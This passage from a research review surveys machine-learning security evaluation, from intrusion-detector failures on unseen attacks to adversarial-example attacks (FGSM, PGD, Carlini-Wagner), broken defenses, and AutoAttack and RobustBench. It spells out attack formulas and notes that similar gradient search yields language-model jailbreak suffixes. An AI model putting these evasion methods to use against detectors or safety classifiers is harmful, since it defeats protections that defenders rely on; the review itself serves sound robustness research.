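The results also varied widely with the random seed. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. So whether these detectors caught a new attack could depend on which flows happened to be in their training sample.

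Zaro also measured how well the detectors withstood altered versions of known attacks, using methods developed for adversarial examples on image classifiers. The simulated attacker could change only the 42 of 82 features that it could plausibly influence from its own side of the exchange, and could at most roughly double a typical one. Under the most effective of these changes, detection of known families stayed at 99.7% for both tree-based detectors, 94.6% for the FT-Transformer and 90.9% for the 1D-CNN. As estimates of how well the detectors would catch new attacks, these figures would have been 24 to 72 percentage points too high. The tree-based detectors did better than the neural networks on both altered and unseen attacks. The random forest and XGBoost scored the same on altered attacks, but XGBoost caught about half as much of the unseen families as the random forest did.

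Other approaches did no better overall. Two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic caught an average of 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks across the six families. Harmless traffic includes many unusual flows, and because only 1% of it was allowed to set off alarms, most attacks were not unusual enough to be flagged. Zaro also had the tree-based detectors raise an alarm when their confidence that a flow was harmless was too low. This raised XGBoost's average to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

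A 1% false alarm rate is a lenient limit. It is ten times DARPA's old goal and would produce about 10,000 false alarms in McHugh's example of a million decisions. A stricter limit could only lower the detection rates. Papers often report a score averaged over all possible thresholds instead of choosing a limit. A perfect detector scores 1 on this measure, and chance gives 0.5. XGBoost scored 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them at the 1% limit.

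The experiment's averages give equal weight to all six attack families, although the web attack figures come from 32 flows per seed and the botnet figures from 221. Zaro draws no conclusions about either family alone. Weighting by the number of flows raises XGBoost's average from 40% to 70%, because the flooding attacks dominate. Every detector still does worse on unseen families than on altered versions of known ones. The neural networks were fairly small, and larger ones might behave differently. The alterations changed the recorded features rather than real packets, so some altered flows may be impossible on a real network. Zaro also did not test any training methods meant to help detectors generalize. Earlier results on unseen attacks were somewhat more encouraging. According to Zaro, Sarhan and colleagues found in 2021 that detectors caught most of the attack classes left out of their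 training but failed on certain groups with very different features.

Some of Zaro's further checks strengthen the result. Flows from one attack session can land in both the training and the test data, which makes known attacks look easier to detect than they are. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier flows and tested them on later ones, their averages on unseen families fell further, to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds, the same three averaged 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%. The two data sets come from the same line of work and describe traffic in the same way, so this second check is less independent than a test on a real company's network would be.

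Zaro trained all four detectors from scratch using standard designs, so the experiment can't show whether years of work on CIC-IDS2017 made detectors narrower. It does show that a detector can score near-perfectly on this benchmark and still miss most of a new family of attacks. Reporting results for old and new attacks separately, as Lincoln Laboratory did in 1999, would have revealed this, and it takes little computing time. Zaro's entire main experiment, with all five seeds, took 76 minutes on one cloud graphics card.

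## 2014 to 2018: attack libraries become the test for image classifiers

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, images that fooled neural networks but that people could not tell from the originals. Battista Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks the same year. The recorded attacks in the DARPA data are the same for every detector, but these attacks are procedures that anyone with the code can run on a new classifier to get images made to fool it. A defender therefore can't simply memorize the images. But each procedure stays the same from one defense to the next unless someone rewrites it, and a defense can make it fail without correcting the classifier's mistakes.

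### Three attacks

Researchers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on an image x with the correct label y. An attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, so the attacker can use it to decide how to change each pixel.

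Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.

In an invented example, an image has four pixels with brightness 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A simple classifier multiplies them by the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 and adds the results. It outputs "7" if the total is positive and "3" if it is negative. The total is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly outputs "7". The loss rises as the total falls, so the gradient's signs are the opposite of the weights' signs: −, +, −, +. Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in these directions gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. The total becomes 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.5, so the classifier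 outputs "3". Each pixel moved by only 0.1, but the total fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

That sum grows with the number of pixels. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. If the weights had the same average size as in the example, changing each pixel by 0.001 would shift the total by about 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of images. The attack works whether or not their explanation is right, which is still in dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were less linear in the direction of an FGSM attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

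A gradient is only reliable close to the image, so one large step can miss mistakes that several small steps would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α inside a bounded region:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

After each step, Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already proposed repeating FGSM in small steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started the search from random points in the allowed region, often several times for each image. Their basic attack on MNIST took 40 steps of 0.01 with an ε of 0.3.

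FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for a mistake. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest change δ that makes the network choose a particular wrong class t:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The term f is positive as long as some other class scores higher than t. The attacker can set κ above zero to require that t outscore the other classes by a wider margin. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works. When they compared possible objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 steps for each value. This formula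 measures the size of a change by Euclidean distance, but Carlini and Wagner also built a version that minimizes the number of changed pixels and one that minimizes the largest change to any pixel. The Euclidean and pixel-counting versions needed changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier attacks. Others later adapted this kind of gradient search to find text suffixes that jailbreak language models.

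### CleverHans turns attacks into a measure

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes CleverHans, a free library of attacks, and explains why researchers needed shared code. If a paper reports high accuracy under attack, the model may be robust, or the researchers may have implemented the attack poorly. Results from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same implementation. By its 2018 revision, the report covered eleven attacks, including the three above.

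The report also includes a model sentence for presenting results, which gives the library version, the attack and its setting, and the accuracy (in the example, 97.9% against FGSM with ε = 0.3). Papernot and colleagues treat any bug fix that affects published scores as a change to the library's interface and raise the major version number, so that readers know not to compare results from before and after the fix.

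Papernot and colleagues then assure researchers who use the library that "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". That claim is too strong, because shared code guards against badly written attacks but not against ones that are too weak or unsuited to the defense. Their example sentence uses FGSM, the weakest of the three attacks above. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. At that setting an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray, so no classifier could really be that accurate. In a 2018 lecture, published as *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow, who also worked on CleverHans, promised only that testing with the library would show that a model withstands the best known attacks.

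Similar libraries followed. *Foolbox* (2017) describes a package that works with more machine learning frameworks than CleverHans and measures how much change to its inputs a model can withstand. Jonas Rauber worked on both libraries. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents IBM's library, which combines attacks with defenses and detectors and accepts models built from decision trees. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) presents CleverHans and Foolbox as ways to make robustness results comparable. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) still cites all three libraries.

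### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and others proposed before they built CleverHans, was an early defense that did very well against published attacks. A network normally converts its raw scores Z into probabilities by making the probability of class i proportional to exp(Zᵢ). During training, defensive distillation divides each score by a constant T, called the temperature, so that the probability is proportional to exp(Zᵢ/T). The defender trains one network this way, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, and then runs the second network with T = 1. In the original tests, this reduced the success rate of the JSMA attack from 95% to 0.5%. JSMA changes a few pixels at a time and later became part of CleverHans.

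Carlini and Wagner explained why the attack had failed. To make confident predictions despite the division by T, the second network learns raw scores about T times larger than usual. With T = 100, the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. When the defender stops dividing, the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds the gradient to exactly zero. An attack that relies on this gradient then fails, even though adversarial examples still exist nearby.

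The first repair came in July 2016, when Carlini and Wagner, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the scores before the conversion to probabilities and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their stronger attack, published the next month, uses the raw scores and succeeded on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defense did make the attacker change the images more, raising the average Euclidean distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

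Choosing and adjusting an attack took some care, even for people who knew why the old ones had failed. Carlini and Wagner corrected for the distilled network's enlarged scores, but FGSM still failed against it, and they could not explain why. A researcher who had stopped there would have concluded that defensive distillation worked.

### Ten detectors

Because adversarial examples were so hard to classify correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know about the detector. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew how the defender had trained the detector but had to develop the attack on a copy trained on other data.

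Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognize adversarial images. On MNIST they caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA attacks. When trained on images from the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, they also caught about 98% of new images from an attacker who ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack's objective so that each image had to fool both the classifier and the detector. The modified attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only 10 to 13% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

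The success of a detector that used the classifier's inner layers depended more on the attack. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of the simple attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary images. The attacker in this comparison knew nothing about the detector, so the difference came from the strength of the attack, though part of it may come from Carlini and Wagner's version of the detector, which they had trouble training.

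Another detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. It looked for patterns of pixels that contribute almost nothing to ordinary images and found more of them in adversarial images. These patterns lay mostly along the border, where MNIST images are nearly always black and attacks usually leave a trace of gray. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the method found no difference between ordinary and adversarial versions of them. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector had exploited a similar quirk of the DARPA data.

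Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Even a tailored attack can fail because its objective was poorly chosen, so one failed attempt doesn't show that a defense works. One detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack used the most obvious objective, and the detector caught 60% of the images. The attack worked only after they chose a better objective.

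### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 researchers were routinely testing defenses with attacks that take many gradient steps, such as PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and some new defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods were robust to white-box attackers without proving it mathematically.

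Athalye and colleagues say that a defense has obfuscated gradients if its design keeps attackers from getting a useful gradient. Such a defense can defeat a standard attack without making the model robust. The attack follows the slope of the loss, like a walker who finds the way downhill by measuring the slope underfoot. If the hillside is replaced with a staircase, the walker finds level ground and stops, although the stairs lead down just as far as the hill did. Similarly, if the slope of the loss is zero, wrong or random, the attack stops or searches in the wrong directions. The tester then records a success for the defense, even though images that fool the classifier still exist and an attacker could find them by searching in another way.

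Gradients are *shattered* when a discontinuous or numerically unstable step in the defense makes them nonexistent or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel has no effect until the brightness crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The encoding's designers meant it to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. We can trace this design choice to FGSM, though more to the theory behind the attack than to its use as a test.

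To get around shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues run the defense unchanged when computing the network's output, but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Suppose a defense g cleans up an image x before passing it to the classifier f. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat g as changing nothing and use the gradient of f at g(x). Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds an adversarial example.

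*Stochastic* gradients come from defenses that use randomness. One of the nine randomly resizes each image and adds a random border before classifying it. An attack that computes the gradient for one random choice may fail against the next. The attacker can instead follow the average gradient over many random choices. Against a defense that randomly switches off neurons, ten samples per step were enough.

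*Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise when a defense passes the image through a very long computation, often by feeding the output of one network into the next many times. Because the gradient is a product of many factors, it can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. Sometimes the attacker can avoid the long computation by searching only among images that the defense would leave unchanged. Against PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating network to remove suspected tampering, a smooth substitute also worked.

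The table gives accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks. The attacks stayed within each paper's threat model, so they succeeded without making larger changes than the defenders had allowed.

| Defense | Type of obfuscated gradient | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
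| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

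Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Of those seven, six failed completely and Defense-GAN failed partly. An accuracy of 5% or 9% counts as complete failure because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would get 10%. The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses because the data sets differ in difficulty and the attacker's limits vary. For example, cascade adversarial training was tested against image changes half as large as those used against the other CIFAR-10 defenses.

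Some of the failures need qualification. Local intrinsic dimensionality, a way to recognize adversarial examples by their distance from other data, was not intended as a defense, its designers told Athalye and colleagues. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generating network can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that some images this network produces also fool the classifier, so a perfect version of the defense would fail completely. The real version finds the nearest image imperfectly, which happens to disrupt the attack. The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend were measured without the adversarial training that their designers had suggested adding.

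Thermometer encoding's designers wrote their own attack for the encoded images, trained the network against it, and reported 80% accuracy. But the network had learned to resist a weak attack, and Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

There is some evidence that the problem was weak testing in general, and not mainly CleverHans, because several developers also devised their own attacks on their defenses and did it badly. The stochastic activation pruning paper tested its defense with a single gradient step, which does not work well against a randomized network. The random resizing paper considered an attack that averages over many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The strongest attack in that paper left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues'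 averaging attack reduced it to zero.

Athalye and colleagues also list three signs that a defense may be obfuscating its gradients: a single-step attack works better than one with many steps, an attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can, or even very large changes to an image sometimes fail to fool the classifier. Thermometer encoding had already shown the second sign in its designers' own results. Images made to fool a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack, which uses the model's internals, left it at 80%.

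They recommend that every new defense face an adaptive attack, and that researchers who try several attacks score each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who uses both leaves 0%. This measure is stricter than the worst-case ASR defined earlier, which uses a single attack for all cases. AutoAttack later automated this kind of test, and a 2020 study broke thirteen more defenses with adaptive attacks.

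Open code made this checking easier. Four of the nine papers had released complete source code when Athalye and colleagues wrote, and Athalye's group published its own versions of the defenses together with the attacks that broke them.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training survived because it makes the attack part of training. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this in 2014 by mixing FGSM images into the training data. The error rate on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but other researchers later broke such networks with attacks that used more computation. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and stated the goal as one formula:

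minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the threat model allows. The inner maximum represents an attacker seeking the most damaging change to an image, and the outer minimum represents a defender choosing parameters to limit the damage. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the network to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats with new attacks on the updated network. If the average loss were close to zero for the worst allowed changes, no attack within S could succeed. But PGD only approximates the worst change, so a low loss against PGD does not rule out a successful attack.

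Mądry and colleagues supported the approximation with experiments. For several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not find images with much higher losses. Results from their CIFAR-10 network were consistent with this. When the attacker could change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the network's accuracy was 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% against a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that it had not been trained on.

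They also trained networks on FGSM alone. When ε was large, these networks learned to recognize the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. They showed no robustness to PGD and did poorly on ordinary images. This is the clearest case so far of a defense that narrowed because of the attack its developers chose, since researchers changed the attack and observed the result. When ε was small, FGSM found nearly the same images as PGD and was a reasonable attack to train on. Training against a known attack therefore need not be harmful if the attack comes close to the worst the threat model allows.

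The score also depended on how much computation the attack used. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network kept 93.2% accuracy against an attack that took 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against one that took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the paper also reports the number of steps and starting points.

The protection reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The robust network scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design trained normally. It also had to be large, because small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

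Mądry and colleagues released their code and publicly challenged others to break the networks. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients and could not disprove the paper's claims, as the 47% in the table reflects. Goodfellow reported the same year that researchers considered the MNIST network highly robust after several months of public attacks. Training a network against an attack can therefore give it real robustness within a stated threat model, even if more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images still fool the network.

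### Whether any real attacker fits the threat model

Gilmer and colleagues questioned the threat model. They found well over fifty papers that used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by no more than ε according to some mathematical measure of distance. Many of these papers presented their work as security research but only occasionally gave a real-world example. Perhaps the most common was an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, though knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it would take no knowledge of machine learning and would work in any light. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling example.

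The usual distance measures don't capture what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but for most images it counts as a large change because nearly every pixel takes on its neighbor's value. A limit on distance also fits malicious software poorly, because its writers can rearrange or encrypt the code however they like as long as it still works, so they have no reason to stay close to an existing file.

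Goodfellow, who had helped write that critique, also explained why researchers had adopted the rules. To score a classifier on an altered image, they need to know the right answer, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If the change is small, they can assume the original label still applies and score the classifier automatically. Goodfellow called this a toy game. It suited basic research because it was clear and hard to win, but it had little to do with most practical security problems.

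The libraries probably strengthened the focus on small changes by offering ready-made attacks that fit these rules, but they did not start it. Gilmer and colleagues trace this focus to the surprise of Szegedy's 2013 discovery, which came before any of the libraries. They exempt from their criticism older research on spam and malware, which had considered more realistic attackers and had little contact with the newer work on images.

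Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would solve the toy game and also protect against changes that are harder to score. By 2018 the best results had instead come from optimizing the measured score directly, and the resulting defenses did not protect against changes outside the permitted set. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 0.3 used in training. Other researchers broke the network with attacks that limited the total change across all pixels instead of the change to each one. Defenses with mathematical proofs had the same weakness, because each proof covered only one measure of distance.

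## 2019 to 2026: AutoAttack and RobustBench set a common standard

After attackers had broken many published defenses, a group that included makers of attacks, defenses and attack libraries wrote guidelines for testing new ones. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) told developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defenses, assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defense except easily replaced secrets, such as fresh random numbers. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers had tuned those attacks against older defenses. Developers should also release their code and trained models. Athalye's group had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them.

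The paper includes a checklist of common mistakes. For example, developers should check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't help the attacker, and that attacks using gradients do better than attacks without them. Carlini and colleagues warned in the first item against following the list mindlessly, and they called the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defense could probably pass every check, while Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the strongest at the time, failed at least one.

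### Checklists as pass tests

Some developers treated the checklist as a form to fill in. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) has an appendix, added after the checklist came out, that goes through it item by item. One response is only "We reported." The response on adaptive attacks names two standard attacks and one designed for the model. The defense may well be sound, but readers can't tell from a list of names how hard anyone tried to break it.

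Developers also misused a list of five signs of obfuscated gradients, which make attacks fail without correcting the classifier's mistakes. The list comes from Athalye and colleagues' 2018 paper. Three of the signs were described earlier, including one-step attacks doing better than attacks with many steps. The other two are that random changes turn up adversarial examples and that allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker. Athalye and colleagues had said that the list might miss some cases. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless used it to decide whether a randomized defense owed its success to obfuscated gradients.

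Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defense that shows none of the five signs. It adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. They adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet. Against an ordinary PGD attack that could change each color value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the noise seemed to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The averaging method came from the same research group as the five signs. The signs are good evidence of a problem, but their absence is only weak evidence that a defense works.

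### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that far more developers were testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. Almost none of the defenses that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 had been tested this way by their developers, compared with a third in the 2018 study and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and broke all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. Because Tramèr and colleagues picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, the results don't show how often defenses fail in general. They needed no new techniques to break them. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense,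 without changing it to suit their own.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer (the top tenth in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the network's scores jump and the gradient at one point reveals little about nearby points. The designers intended this, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defense with adversarial training. Their main black-box test used adversarial images made for a separately trained copy of the network, and such attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image, which revealed the overall slope beneath the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. A network of the same design keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding k-winners-take-all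 had removed nearly all of that protection.

In another case the developers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to withstand attack. The defense trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The developers wrote an attack for this design that, after fooling the classifier, was designed to raise the scores of the detectors for wrong classes in general, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the defense allowed to reject 5% of ordinary images. The developers had followed the checklist's advice to change the attack's objective where appropriate, but following that advice doesn't show whether the new objective is a good one.

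A third case supports the use of shared code. Instead of using CleverHans or Foolbox, the developers wrote their own version of PGD, which left out the step that takes the gradient's sign. They later said they had meant to leave it out. At one setting, this attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time with the usual loss but more than 32% of the time with another. Tramèr and colleagues found the missing step because of this gap, since success rates with the two losses normally differ by only a few percentage points.

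Even so, they asked researchers not to use their attacks as templates. For any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, so testing against earlier attacks is only a sanity check.

### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) took nearly the opposite approach in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had seen researchers try to follow the 2019 advice and still test their defenses badly. They thought this happened because someone had to retune the attacks for every new defense. Their solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. The user supplies a classifier, some images and a limit ε on how much the attacks can change each image.

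Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and the best size differs between classifiers. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed region, and shortens them as it goes. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the highest loss found has not increased since the last check and the step size did not change at that check.

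AutoAttack begins by running Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. As defensive distillation had shown, very large raw scores can make this loss's gradient round to zero. AutoAttack therefore runs Auto-PGD again with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its basic form is:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

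Here z_y is the raw score for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If a defense multiplies every score by 100, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient disappears, but the DLR loss is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, one at a time.

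The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It doesn't use gradients, so misleading ones don't affect it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

None of AutoAttack's four attacks would have been enough alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, while the version with the DLR loss reduced it to 0%. On a k-winners-take-all network, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

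Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 that did not use randomness, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The exception was 0.03 points higher, and its developers had restarted their own attack 180 times. The measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. The network with the highest reported accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 comparison fell from 68.7% to 36.5%, which put it well below Mądry's. AutoAttack changed the ranking a great deal because each team had originally chosen its own attacks, whereas the new ImageNet images described earlier had lowered every model's accuracy but hardly changed the ranking.

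Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out its limits in a revision of their paper. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they attacked, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their attacks had succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that detect adversarial examples.

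### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Other rankings limit the total change to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, use the similar CIFAR-100 dataset, or use ImageNet with a limit of 4 per color value. A few measure accuracy on corrupted images without an attacker.

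Developers who want to enter a defense in RobustBench must publish a paper and share the trained network. The rules exclude classifiers that generally have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each image. These features often defeat standard attacks without making a network much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that excluding such defenses could bias the leaderboard, and promised to relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard way to test them.

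The RobustBench organizers run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves, so defenses are tested independently, as they were in the DARPA evaluations. But the test is public, so developers can run it as often as they like while designing a defense. To keep defenses from adapting to AutoAttack, the organizers invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard ranks entries by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and also shows their AutoAttack scores. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on outside attacks but received too few. AutoAttack also warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since this suggests the gradients are misleading.

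RobustBench also offers more than 80 trained networks for download. Researchers had been testing new attacks mostly on two well-known defenses, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to those two defenses.

### Thirty points of progress on one problem

The table shows the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking, by the year each paper appeared. No paper from 2022 beat the previous best, and the newest entries date from 2024.

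| Year | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

An ordinary network scores 0% on this test. Defended networks also lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they used to. Mądry and colleagues' network classifies 87.1% of these images correctly and the current leader 93.7%, compared with 94.8% for the leaderboard's ordinary network.

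Most of these gains seem to be real. When the 2021 leader's developers added another attack to AutoAttack, accuracy fell only from 66.58% to 66.56%. For most other entries the two scores are identical, although this may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) searched for stronger attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, using a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one fools the most additional images per step of computation. The resulting set, which was not adjusted to any particular defense, produced a new lowest accuracy for 29 of 45 leading entries. AutoAttack's scores were therefore often too high, even for defenses that met the entry rules.

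The standard also exposed weak claims. The four defenses at the bottom of the ranking keep less than 2% accuracy under attack, and two of them had appeared at leading conferences. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits Tramèr and colleagues' guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defenses that gain attention, but gives no count.

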